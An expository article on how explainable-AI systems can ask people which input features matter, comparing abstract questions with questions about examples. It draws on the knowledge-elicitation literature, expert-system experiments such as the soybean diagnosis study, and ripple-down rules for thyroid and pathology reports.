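# Asking people which features matter: example-based and abstract questions in explainable AI

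## What is being asked, and the ways to ask it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for showing people how a machine learning model arrives at its predictions. Most of these methods only pass information from the model to the person. Some systems also need people, such as doctors, loan officers or film-goers, to indicate which parts of the input they consider relevant to the decision. A designer can ask this in general terms or about particular cases, and can request anything from a yes or no to an exact number. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recommended asking about a few particular cases and accepting rough answers. Their advice draws on knowledge elicitation, the study and practice of getting people, usually experts, to express what they know.

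### What the model used and what should matter

A feature is one input that a model uses, such as a word in a review, an applicant's income or a patch of an image. A feature-based explanation explains a single prediction by scoring how much each feature contributed to it. If a model rejects a loan application, the explanation might show that the applicant's low income contributed heavily to the rejection.

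One widely used way to compute such scores is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, and copies that stay close to the original count for more in the fit. Write $f$ for the classifier, $g$ for the simple model, $z$ for an altered copy, $z'$ for the list of words left in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ for its closeness to the original text $x$. LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

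$$\sum \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

while using no more than a fixed number of words. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. SHAP, another scoring method, is more common still: *The explanation dialogues* (2025) put downloads of its Python package at 193 million by February 2024.

Scores of this kind describe the model, which can make correct predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held out from training. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word did predict the label in that collection, though no reader would say it should count.

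Feature relevance here means how much a person thinks a feature should count in judging a case. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the task decision boundary, which separates cases by their true answers, from the model decision boundary, which separates them by the model's predictions. The model's errors lie between the two. The paper proves that an explanation computed from the model alone can help a person predict what the model will do, but can't help them find the true answer or spot an error any better than the bare prediction does, unless they have some intuition about the task. It gives the example of an alien who knows no human language. A highlight on "basketball" shows the alien that the model associates this string with the sports category, but the alien can't tell whether the association is a mistake. A human reader knows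 enough to judge, and questions about relevance are meant to elicit that knowledge.

The reader can be wrong, though. Chen and colleagues mention a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that gave weight to the word "Chicago". The word carried some information, even though most people would dismiss it. The fake reviews in that collection came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. So the features a person thinks should count, the features that predict the answer and the features the model uses can all differ. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) similarly distinguishes "natural" from "model" uses of importance scores: a geneticist wants to know which genes influence a disease, while an engineer wants to know which genes a given model relies on. The geneticist may be misled by a score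 that suits the engineer's purpose.

Research on language models calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual computation and plausible if people find it convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful. Asking people which features are relevant gives a designer a standard for plausibility but not for faithfulness, because the people questioned cannot observe the model's computation.

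### Why a system would ask

One purpose of asking is to tailor explanations. A LIME explanation of a film review may highlight "this" and "was" along with "masterpiece", leaving the reader to pick out the sensible words. Lai and colleagues collected judgements of relevance on ten reviews and used them to train a small "belief prediction model", which uses a person's answers on a few examples to predict what that person would find relevant in new ones. Their system then greyed out the highlighted words that the person would probably consider irrelevant. One aim was to reduce over-reliance, which means following a model's prediction when it is wrong. Trimmed explanations may not suit every setting, since participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) were less likely to express preferences about selective information in complex contexts such as medical decisions.

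Judgements of relevance can also be used to correct the model itself. A rationale is the part of an example that a person marks as the reason for a judgement. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses rationales to steer which words a hate-speech classifier attends to. When several annotators marked the same text, the rationale included each word that at least half of them had chosen. A much larger collection comes from cancer registration in the United States, where software suggests a diagnosis for each pathology report. A specialist who disagrees with the suggestion enters the right diagnosis and highlights the passages that support it. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) took 99,125 rationales from 89,718 such reports and used each one as an additional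 training example for the classifier.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns to withhold a prediction when its explanation is poor. People can help train the system by flagging features whose scores look wrong.

Other problems have too little data to show which features matter. In *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions in Small Data Sets*, Micallef, Sundin and colleagues (2016) wanted to predict how often papers in artificial intelligence would be cited. They had 457 keywords as features but only 162 documents, half of which they kept for testing. With so many more features than documents, a model can easily mistake chance patterns for real ones. A researcher in the field already knows that machine learning papers containing "neural" tend to be cited more, and the system can start from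 that knowledge instead of learning it from 81 papers.

### One review, four questions

An example-based question asks a person which features matter in a particular case they are considering. It is easily confused with an example-based explanation, in which the system justifies its prediction to a person by showing cases from its training data, either typical members of the predicted class or close neighbours of the case at hand. For example, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed people two similar training cases with the model's predictions and the true answers. Evidence that such explanations help people make decisions is not evidence that examples help people say what they consider relevant.

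Suppose a system needs to know which words a person considers relevant when judging film reviews, and one of the reviews is this invented one:

> I went in expecting a bad film. The first hour is slow, but the last scene is beautiful, and I walked home smiling.

The person reads it as positive. The model predicts negative and highlights "bad", "slow" and "film" as negative words, and "last" and "beautiful" as positive ones. The answers below are invented too.

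| Way of asking | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract question | Which words matter when you judge whether a film review is positive or negative? | Words of praise or complaint, like "brilliant" or "boring" |
| Open-ended question about the example | Which words in this review matter for judging it? | "beautiful", "smiling" |
| Critique of the model's highlights | Do you agree that each highlighted word is important? | Agree: "slow", "beautiful". Disagree: "bad", "film", "last" |
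| Request for numerical weights | How much does each word in this review count, from −10 to +10? | "beautiful" +8, "smiling" +6, "slow" −3, all others 0 |

The abstract question, which the person answers without seeing a review, yields a rule that covers words that don't appear in this review. That is an advantage if the system will process thousands of reviews. But in this review, the rule selects "bad", which describes only what the reviewer expected, and leaves out "smiling", which is neither praise nor complaint. Someone also has to decide which words count as praise.

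With open-ended input, the person picks the relevant features of an example unaided, which brings in "smiling". But the answer doesn't show why the person left out "slow". It may have seemed irrelevant, the ending may have outweighed it, or the person may have overlooked it. A learning system usually needs examples of irrelevant words as well as relevant ones, and this kind of answer supplies only the relevant ones. Lai and colleagues filled the gap by drawing unselected words at random and treating them as irrelevant.

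With critique-based input, the person agrees or disagrees with the features that a model's explanation marks as important. The person can now explicitly reject "film" but can't mention "smiling", because the model never highlighted it and the form has no place to add it. (Stradiotti and colleagues do let users flag features that the explanation did not show.) Rejecting "bad" could mean that the word is irrelevant, or that it matters and the model has misread it. The agreement with "slow" is also uncertain, since the same person left the word out when choosing freely. Seeing a suggestion first can pull a person's answer towards it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring.

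The numbers appear to provide the most information, since they give a direction, an order and a size for every word. However, they do not show how words act together. "Expecting" cancels "bad", and a separate weight for each word cannot record that. It is also unclear whether the person would give "beautiful" an 8 again next week, or means anything different by 8 than by 7. A number given this way is a stated weight, the importance a person reports for a feature. An inferred weight is the importance a researcher recovers statistically from the same person's judgements of many cases, and it may differ from the stated weight. Some systems ask for numbers. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, describe EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows which words it uses to tell work messages from personal ones and lets the user raise or lower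 their weights directly.

These four questions differ in more than one respect. Precision, meaning how finely the person states relevance (yes or no, a ranking, a numerical weight), can vary independently of whether the question uses an example. Micallef and colleagues asked an abstract question that took coarse answers. Their experts marked isolated keywords as relevant or not, without seeing a document. The researchers chose yes or no as a compromise between exact coefficients, which are laborious to give, and discarding features altogether. Questions about examples can also take more precise answers, as when a loan officer ranks one applicant's features or gives each a numerical weight. An experiment that compared abstract requests for weights with yes-or-no questions about examples could therefore find a large difference without showing whether it came from the precision or the examples.

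### The recommendation

Lai and colleagues gave their advice while setting out a range of possible designs, and said that they wanted to lay out options "rather than to make conclusive recommendations". The advice contains three claims, any of which could hold without the others:

1. People are often better at articulating what they know when they have examples in front of them.
2. Open-ended and critique-based input are both workable ways to ask about an example.
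3. Low-precision answers, such as selecting or ranking features, suit human reasons, which are often qualitative.

Lai and colleagues support their claim about examples by citing Cooke (1994), *Varieties of Knowledge Elicitation Techniques*, a review of methods and their strengths and weaknesses. The idea is appealing because a concrete case gives people something to react to when they can't easily explain what they do. According to *Eliciting Expertise*, a chapter on building expert systems, practice can make a skill so routine that experts "no longer know what they do or why". Lai and colleagues did not test the claim, however. No one in their experiments answered an abstract question or gave numerical weights, so the results bear directly only on open-ended and critique-based input. They rely on Tim Miller's 2019 survey of social-science research on explanation for their claim that human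 reasons are qualitative.

Statisticians face a similar choice when they ask analysts to state beliefs before seeing data. With the usual tools, analysts specify a probability distribution for each parameter of a model, such as a coefficient for the effect of education on income. *PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2025) instead lets analysts build a plausible dataset from statements such as "people in their 40s earn between $40,000 and $60,000", and derives the distributions from it. Seventeen analysts new to this kind of statistics tried both approaches. They felt they could express their knowledge more clearly with the dataset, and the resulting distributions were closer to their expectations. This is modest evidence for concrete questions. However, the new tool also had its own linked charts, which may have helped, and describing relations between quantities is quite different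 from picking the relevant words in a review.

The claim about examples has to rest mainly on experiments that compare ways of questioning experts, working systems that collect expertise case by case, and studies that compare stated weights with inferred ones. Research on anchoring and direct comparisons of open-ended answers with critiques can help show whether both kinds of response are workable. The evidence on precision comes from how consistently people repeat their answers and whether finer answers make a learning system more accurate.

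## Experiments comparing ways of questioning experts

Research on questioning experts grew largely out of work on expert systems, programs that aim to match a human specialist within a narrow field. An early one, DENDRAL, was developed from 1965 and worked out part of a chemical's structure from its mass spectrum. Such programs usually store knowledge as rules, for example that a patient with a temperature above 101 degrees has a fever. A programmer who knows little medicine has to get the rules from a doctor, and this process was so slow that in 1977 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called it the "critical bottleneck". Nicholson (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, attributes part of the delay to experts' difficulty in explaining how they reach decisions. A 1989 survey listed 65 software tools for acquiring knowledge from experts, but few researchers had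 compared the methods of questioning in controlled experiments.

Cooke's 1994 review, which Lai and colleagues cite for the value of examples, collects methods from fields including counselling, linguistics and anthropology. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reading Summary* (2005) lists its three families of methods as observations and interviews, process tracing, and conceptual techniques. Process tracing follows someone's reasoning through a task, for instance by having them think aloud. Conceptual techniques map how a person groups and relates the things in a field. A review can direct readers to evidence about examples, but it does not test them. The three families also do not separate abstract questions from example-based ones, since an interviewer can ask about medicine in general or about yesterday's patient. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) divides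 the methods differently, into analysis of the tasks that experts usually perform, interviews, and contrived tasks that can reveal an expert's reasoning without asking about it.

### Reasons to use cases

One reason to watch experts at work is that people remember best in the context where they learned something. Shadbolt points out in *Eliciting Expertise* that an expert in an interview may therefore not have access to the same information as an expert doing the job. Experts whose skill has become routine may also be unable to say much more in an interview than "I don't know how I do that". Some knowledge, such as the ability to recognise a pattern by eye, may never have been verbal.

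Shadbolt also warns that experts often make a good decision and then give a spurious account of why they made it. This is a reason to distrust answers to example-based questions as well as interviews, since a person who has just judged a film review correctly can still be wrong about which words led to the judgement. Spurious reasons are a problem for the builder of an expert system, who wants rules that reproduce the expert's decisions. They matter less when people are asked which features *should* count, because an answer can be useful even if it played no part in the person's own judgement, as long as the person stands by it on reflection.

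Shadbolt concludes that techniques for following an expert through real problems "may be necessary, but will not be sufficient", and that a good programme of questioning uses several methods.

### How the techniques work

Shadbolt illustrates most of the techniques with the same task, telling igneous rocks apart, which makes the answers easy to compare.

In a structured interview, the interviewer plans the questions and keeps the expert on the general principles of the field. The expert does not work through a case that the interviewer has chosen. The interview runs as follows:

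1. The expert spends about ten minutes outlining the task: the possible outcomes, the variables that affect the choice between them, and the main rules connecting the two.
2. The interviewer takes each rule in turn and asks when it applies and when it does not.
3. The interviewer repeats the second step until the expert has nothing to add.

A small set of standard questions keeps the answers usable. The interviewer asks "Why would you do that?" to turn a remark into a rule, and "What if it were not the case that…?" to learn what the expert would do in other conditions. One geologist interviewed this way said they would look at a rock's grain size. When asked why, the geologist explained that coarse crystals mean the rock cooled slowly, deep underground. The interviewer could then write the rule that if the grain is coarse, the rock formed at depth. Of all the techniques here, this comes closest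 to asking an abstract question about features, but it also uses examples. Shadbolt suggests first asking for a typical case or the last case the expert dealt with, and later for an unusual one.

In protocol analysis, an expert solves a problem while thinking aloud. The interviewer records and transcribes the session, then picks out features, rules and steps from the transcript. In one transcript, a geologist picks up a specimen, remarks on its coarse grain and large crystals, and almost at once identifies it as Shap granite, adding that "everybody's seen" it and that it is a typical teaching specimen. The geologist mentions the pink colour, the clear quartz and the small black flakes of biotite only after naming the rock. The transcript doesn't show whether these later features contributed to the identification or whether the geologist was describing a rock already recognised.

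Thinking aloud is also tiring, and it can disrupt the skill under study, much as people drive worse when they attend to every gauge and gear change. Each session takes so long that the interviewer can cover only a few problems, and Shadbolt thinks it is hard to derive general principles from so few.

In the critical decision method, the expert recounts a real incident from memory, such as a fire or a medical emergency. The interviewer then goes back through it to establish the order of events, ask about cues ("What were you seeing, hearing, smelling?") and explore what would have happened if something had been different. A session lasts around two hours. One weakness of relying on memory is that experts in busy jobs sometimes merge several incidents and become confused when the interviewer asks for a timeline.

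Card sorting is a conceptual technique. The interviewer writes the names of things on cards, and the expert sorts the cards into piles, labels the piles, and then sorts again on a different principle. One geologist sorted 18 rock names seven times, by grain size, colour, where the rock formed, olivine content, quartz content, percentage of silica and density. The interviewer can then write a rule for each rock from the piles it was placed in. Some of the seven conditions in the rule for andesite are redundant because the geologist placed every fine-grained rock among those that form at the surface. None of the seven sorts separated dunite, lherzolite and peridotite, so the geologist must either use a further feature to tell them apart or name them on other grounds.

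In a laddered grid, the interviewer guides the expert through the same kind of structure, drawing a hierarchy while asking for examples of medium-grained rocks, or for the key difference between dolerite and granodiorite. The geologist said the key difference was the presence or amount of quartz.

George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in the psychology of personality in 1955. The interviewer presents three items and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. An astronomer might say that Mercury and Venus differ from Jupiter in size. The astronomer then rates all the other planets on size, for example on a scale from 1 for Mercury to 7 for Jupiter, and repeats the process with another three planets until they can think of no new distinctions. Cluster analysis, a statistical method, then groups the items with similar ratings. In Shadbolt's example, it joined Jupiter with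 Saturn and Uranus with Neptune, then joined the two pairs at about 80% similarity. The resulting group was the gas giants, a category the expert hadn't named.

Card sorts and repertory grids are concrete but not example-based in the sense that matters for explainable AI, because the expert sees a word such as "granite" rather than a particular piece of rock. The answers therefore show which features separate *kinds* of things.

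### How much experts produce, and how fast

Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, compared the structured interview, protocol analysis, card sorting and the laddered grid in two fields, with eight experts in each. The experts were archaeologists who identified either flint tools or pottery. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, explain the design. Every archaeologist used one technique close to ordinary talk or work (the interview or protocol analysis) and one contrived technique (the card sort or the laddered grid). The researchers rewrote all the answers as if-then rules and scored each technique by its yield for the time spent:

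$$\text{gain per minute} = \frac{\text{number of conditions in the rules}}{\text{minutes of questioning} + \text{minutes of transcribing and coding}}$$

Protocol analysis, the only one of the four techniques in which the expert works on an actual problem, was the least efficient. It still captured a large amount of knowledge in these experiments, according to Shadbolt and colleagues, including some that was difficult to get by other means. A technique can produce a lot and still come last because the formula counts the time spent on transcription and coding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half an hour of thinking aloud yields 60 conditions but takes another 90 minutes to transcribe and code, for a gain of 0.5 conditions a minute. A card sort that yields 40 conditions in half an hour and needs ten minutes of coding gains 1 condition a minute.

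A system that asks people about the words in a review avoids most of this work, because a person who clicks on "beautiful" and "smiling" leaves nothing to transcribe. The low score is therefore evidence against thinking aloud as an efficient way to write rules, but only weak evidence against showing people examples. The score is also limited because it leaves out the time needed to prepare a session and gives trivial and important conditions equal weight. There were only eight experts in each field, and the results differed somewhat between flint and pottery.

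Earlier experiments by the same group show how far people's performance on cases can exceed what they say about them. In 1987 the researchers questioned 32 geology students, whose teachers could supply a complete set of correct rules for comparison. Together the students covered the field well, but each student's answers covered only about 30% of it. Yet the students who thought aloud misidentified very few rocks, so they had the missing knowledge in some form. A single session, whether about general principles or specimens, had not brought much of it into words. A system that asks a person about ten examples is likely to leave a similar gap.

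In the 1990 paper, Burton and colleagues also questioned people who knew nothing about a field, and these people built plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. A fluent, sensible-looking list of features is therefore poor evidence that the person knows which features matter. If a designer asks members of the public which findings should count in a diagnosis, most will probably give a reasonable answer, and the designer will not be able to distinguish it from a doctor's by the answer alone.

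In a smaller experiment, *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987) questioned a specialist in lighting for industrial inspection using a structured interview, a card sort and a case-based game of twenty questions. In the game, the interviewer has a problem in mind and the expert has to ask for the facts needed to solve it. One session, which Shadbolt reprints, was about inspecting wooden objects the size of a table top. The expert asked how many surfaces the inspector had to check, what the fault looked like and what colour the wood was. After learning that the faults were pencil marks on dark wood, the expert said that contrast would be a problem. The interviewer never has to ask which features are relevant, because the expert shows this by requesting some facts and ignoring others.

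The interview and the game produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort produced fewer. Two people extracted the rules separately and agreed slightly more often on those from the interview. A smaller share of the rules from the game could be used in the finished program. The researchers then posted the rules to the expert to check, and found no evident difference between the techniques in the share accepted. Small differences mean little with a single expert, but the experiment gives no sign that starting from a case produces better rules than talking about the subject in general.

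Shadbolt notes, citing this experiment, that experts' opinions of a technique did not indicate its value. For example, experts often feel that they are doing badly in a card sort even when it yields as much as an interview. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on how clearly people feel they have expressed themselves. In the PriorWeaver study, one of the findings in favour of a concrete dataset was of this kind.

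### Contrasting objects and describing them

In a larger experiment, Nicholson replaced the interviewer with a computer program. It questioned 32 volunteers about eight everyday objects, chosen so that anyone living in Britain could identify them. The volunteers were students, academics and staff of a computer company. Each was to use two methods, in sessions at least a week apart, and half started with each method. Ten dropped out, leaving 22 who completed both.

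One method was a repertory grid. The program showed three objects, and the user picked the odd one out and named the trait that set it apart. In one of the program's illustrations, an elastic band and a hair grip are "bendable" and a button is not. The user then rated every object on that trait from 1 to 5, and the program reduced the ratings to yes, no or "don't care". In the other method, volunteers listed the features they needed to consider to tell the objects apart, such as shape, material and colour, and the possible values of each. They then described at least one example of every object by choosing from those values. In both cases, a learning algorithm called ID3 turned the descriptions into rules by repeatedly choosing the feature that best separated the remaining objects.

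To test the rules, the program generated random combinations of features, asked the volunteer who had supplied the rules to name each object, and checked whether the rules gave the same name. Rules from described examples matched the volunteer's answer 77% of the time, and rules from the grid 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Neither figure is high for such familiar objects, though some of the random combinations matched no real object, which made them harder to name consistently.

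Describing examples took 31.1 minutes on average, compared with 36.1 for the grid, and Nicholson concluded that the grid demands more effort. The difference was clearest, and statistically significant, when volunteers had to supply the features, which took 9.3 minutes when they listed them directly and 11.7 when they worked through groups of three. The grid also tended to produce negative traits like "non-metallic", which are awkward to use later.

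Both methods rely on examples, and the volunteers had the objects in front of them throughout, so the experiment doesn't test abstract questioning. The faster method still used the more general of the two questions, which asked what a person needs to consider across all eight objects. Making people focus on three particular items at a time took longer and did not lead to more accurate rules. Apparently, naming specific items in a question can make it harder to answer.

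### Stated rules and rules learned from diagnoses

The result that seems to favour examples most strongly comes from plant disease. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Plant pathologists supplied one set by describing how they make a diagnosis. A computer program produced the other from several hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, published figures in 1983 for both sets on 340 cases:

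| | Rules stated by pathologists | Rules learned from diagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere in the list offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |
| Minimum score for a diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.80 |

A gap of 26 percentage points in the first row is large, but the way the stated rules worked suggests that the pathologists' knowledge of symptoms was not the main problem. Each rule divides the symptoms of a disease into significant and confirmatory ones. The system averages how well the plant meets the conditions in each group, giving $S$ and $C$, and then computes

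$$\text{score} = 0.8\,S + 0.2\,C$$

For powdery mildew, the significant conditions are occurrence in August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface of the leaf. The confirmatory ones are low rainfall and a temperature that is normal or higher. If a plant falls ill in August after normal rainfall and temperatures, with abnormal leaves and mildew on top, it meets all the significant conditions and half the confirmatory ones, so it scores $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. The same plant meets six of the seven significant conditions for downy mildew and half the confirmatory ones, so it scores about 0.79 for that disease. The system proposes powdery mildew first and, because the scores are within 0.2 of each other, lists downy mildew as an alternative.

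The researchers, not the pathologists, set the weights at 0.8 and 0.2. The stated rules put the right disease on a list of about three in 96.9% of cases, so the pathologists had probably named mostly the right symptoms, and much of the error came from how the system combined them to choose one disease. Nicholson also objects that the two sets of rules used different minimum scores. With only one result for each set, we can't tell how they would compare at the same minimum score. Nicholson's other objection is that Michalski and Chilausky described the questioning of the pathologists only as a "conference with the experts", so a poor interview could account for some of the difference.

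More important for the question of relevance, the pathologists who diagnosed the cases did not have to say which symptoms mattered. They could label a case "powdery mildew" without pointing to the mildew on the upper leaf surface as the reason. A program that learns from such labels may therefore rely on symptoms that no pathologist would choose, much as the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". The learned rule for purple seed stain, for example, gives two ways to reach the diagnosis. One includes purple seeds, along with incidental facts such as normal plant height. The other requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, and the seeds need not be purple. That may work well enough among the 17 diseases in the system, but it is a strange way to describe purple seed stain.

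In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (1986), Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues wrote that experts are known to be better at giving good examples and counterexamples than at formalising their knowledge as rules. They cited the soybean work as evidence that learned rules can outperform stated ones. In one of their own tests, on medical records, learned rules correctly predicted whether breast cancer would recur in 66% of cases, against 64% for five specialists. The specialists judged cases and did not state any rules, so this test did not compare learned rules with stated ones. Cutting the learned rules from 160 conditions to 7 raised their accuracy to 68%. When a long and a short set of rules predict about equally well, a designer can't tell from their accuracy which features a doctor would consider relevant.

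### Asking the same people for rules and for examples

A 1988 experiment by Lundell, which Nicholson reviews, comes closer to a direct comparison. It drew on the psychologist John Anderson's theory that beginners hold their knowledge of a task as facts they can put into words. In this theory, practice then creates a second version that works automatically and that the person cannot consciously retrieve. Lundell reasoned that novices should be the better source of rules and experts the better source of typical examples.

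Volunteers learned an invented diagnostic task, and Lundell divided them into skilled and unskilled groups at the median test score. Everyone filled in four questionnaires, giving rules in two, typical cases in one, and diagnoses of randomly generated cases in one. Lundell built small expert systems from the answers and measured their accuracy. Nicholson considers the findings consistent with Anderson's theory but doubts parts of the design, because the line between skilled and unskilled was arbitrary and the questionnaires already listed the possible symptoms and diagnoses, which a real expert would have to supply. The volunteers therefore never had to come up with the relevant features themselves, with or without an example.

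If the theory is right, examples should help most with people who have practised a skill for years without having to explain it. Shadbolt similarly distinguishes academics, who see their subject as an organised body of theory and are used to teaching it, from practitioners, who think from one case to the next. A professor of medicine may answer an abstract question well, where a busy ward doctor would do better with a patient's notes. Shadbolt and colleagues mention research that treats reading as an expert skill, and readers of film reviews resemble the ward doctor because few people have had to state rules for deciding whether a review is favourable.

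None of these experiments asked one group which features matter in general and another which matter in a particular case, and then checked whose answers were better. They do give reason to expect a case to help, because people perform well on cases while leaving much of their knowledge unsaid. But they also show that examples are not always better. Thinking aloud on real problems produced the least for the time it took, a case-based game did no better than an interview, and working case by case makes general principles difficult to reach. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods then in use, concluded that none is best in every situation. Burton's group found that contrived tasks tended to bring out knowledge that interviews and thinking aloud had missed, which is a reason to combine methods. A designer could do this by showing people a few cases and then asking whether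 their reasons hold elsewhere. Ripple-down rules, a method for building expert systems, instead start from cases alone and have an expert correct the system whenever it gets one wrong.

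## Working systems in which experts answer case by case

Ripple-down rules grew out of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, a program that added comments to thyroid test results to help general practitioners interpret them. Researchers at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney began the work. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, reports that GARVAN-ES1 was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use and was maintained from 1984 until at least 1989.

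Much of the maintenance was correcting wrong comments. An expert would give the correct comment and a reason for it, and someone then had to change the rules to match. The change could introduce errors into comments on other reports that had been correct. To catch this, the maintainers kept a collection of "cornerstone cases", each of which had once required a change, and reran them all after every change.

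The maintainers also noticed that experts at the institute typically looked at the results, made a recommendation and then, if asked, pointed to a few features that accounted for it. Ripple-down rules follow the same order, and the expert enters the rules without a programmer.

### How a correction works

A ripple-down system starts with a default conclusion, such as "no comment", and grows by exceptions. Each correction has five steps:

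1. The system shows its conclusion for a case that has come up in the expert's ordinary work.
2. If the expert disagrees, they enter the right conclusion.
3. The system finds the rule that gave the wrong conclusion and retrieves its cornerstone case, the one for which an expert originally wrote that rule. It lists the differences between the two cases.
4. The expert picks one or more differences that justify the new conclusion.
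5. The system turns the choice into an exception to the faulty rule and stores the new case as the cornerstone of that exception.

Nobody edits or deletes the old rule. The following invented patients show how this works for a thyroid test. TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, T4 is the main hormone it makes, and thyroxine tablets replace T4 in people whose thyroid makes too little.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
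|---|---|---|---|
| TSH | high | high | high |
| T4 | low | normal | normal |
| Takes thyroxine | no | no | yes |
| Sex | female | male | female |
| Age | 61 | 34 | 58 |

Suppose an expert has written one rule for Patient A, which adds the comment "underactive thyroid" if TSH is high. When Patient B's results arrive, the system makes the same comment. The expert disagrees because B's T4 is normal, and enters "mildly underactive, repeat the test" instead. The system then puts A and B side by side and lists their differences in T4, sex and age, and the expert picks B's normal T4.

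For Patient C, the system now comments "mildly underactive, repeat the test". The expert disagrees again. C is already on treatment, so the high TSH suggests that the dose is too low or that C has been missing tablets. This time the system compares C with B, and the differences are the tablets, sex and age. The expert picks the tablets. The rules are now:

- Rule 0. Always: no comment.
  - Rule 1. Except if TSH is high: underactive thyroid.
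    - Rule 2. Except if T4 is normal: mildly underactive, repeat the test.
      - Rule 3. Except if the patient takes thyroxine: check the dose and whether the patient takes the tablets.

The system works down from the top, and the last rule that applies gives the comment.

The expert did not pick high TSH in either correction, although it is the reason to suspect a thyroid problem in all three patients. It could not appear in the lists because the patients share it. The expert was answering what makes one case different from another, which is a narrower question than which features matter in a case. To get the fuller answer for Patient C, a reader has to collect the conditions along the whole path: high TSH, normal T4, and thyroxine.

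The system also checks an exception only when its parent rule applies. If a fourth patient takes thyroxine and has a high TSH but a low T4, rule 2 does not apply, so the system never reaches rule 3. It outputs "underactive thyroid" without mentioning the tablets, and the expert has to pick the same feature again. The advantage is that rule 3 can't change any comment outside its small branch.

Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, describe a later version that can attach several conclusions to one case. A new rule may then have to exclude many stored cases, and there may be no single feature that excludes them all. For instance, a normal T4 might separate the new patient from one stored case, while the tablets separate the patient from another. The system therefore shows the expert one stored case at a time. After the expert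 picks a difference, the system drops every stored case ruled out by that choice and shows one of the rest, until none remain.

Kang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of feature matters, using programs in place of human experts. A machine learning method derived rules from a complete data set, and those rules then chose features from the difference lists as a ripple-down system grew case by case. They did this for chess, tic-tac-toe and the GARVAN-ES1 data. On cases held back for testing, the system made about as many errors as one that learned directly from the cases, and this was broadly true even when the simulated expert added only one relevant feature at a time. The system did clearly worse only when the simulated expert picked differences at random, so an expert given a list of differences still needs to know which ones matter. The experiment didn't measure how well people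 choose, since no people took part.

### Reasons that hold in a context

Compton and Jansen, who developed the method, traced the trouble with GARVAN-ES1 to the kind of answer experts give. In their view, experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it, and the justification varies with the situation in which someone asks for it. It is "accurate and adequate" in that situation, but problems begin when an engineer stores it as a general rule.

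In Rule 3, for example, "the patient takes thyroxine" is a good reason to check the dose when TSH is high. Used alone as a rule, it would prompt a dose check for every patient whose treatment is working. The expert didn't mention the high TSH because two high results were already on the screen.

Shadbolt treats experts' spurious accounts of their decisions as a hazard for the interviewer. Compton and Jansen go further, arguing that even a good answer is a justification made for the occasion. In *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton concludes that all knowledge acquisition must be incremental and based on cases. That is too strong for the evidence, which came from watching experts maintain one system. The geologist's rule about coarse grain holds for igneous rocks in general, and the soybean pathologists' stated rules nearly always put the right disease on a short list. Kang and colleagues make the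 milder claim that an expert usually judges cases well but "is not good at providing knowledge in abstract forms". They cite earlier work for this claim but did not test it.

The argument supports asking about examples, but it also casts doubt on the common practice of using the answers outside their original context. Lai and colleagues' belief prediction model has to do this to apply them to new reviews. A reader who picks "slow" as relevant in a review of a thriller may not think it counts against a nature documentary. Ripple-down rules limit this risk by keeping each reason attached to the conditions under which the expert gave it, and by letting the expert object when it doesn't apply to the next case.

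### What laboratories have recorded

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, gives its history. PEIRS started with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, all built by a doctor training in the specialty. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day. About 100 of them received comments, and a pathologist checked those comments. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

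Members of the same group then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the technology. Pathologists learn to use it in a few days and write the rules themselves. According to the appendix, customers at more than 90 sites use over 800 rule sets, the largest of which has about 16,000 rules.

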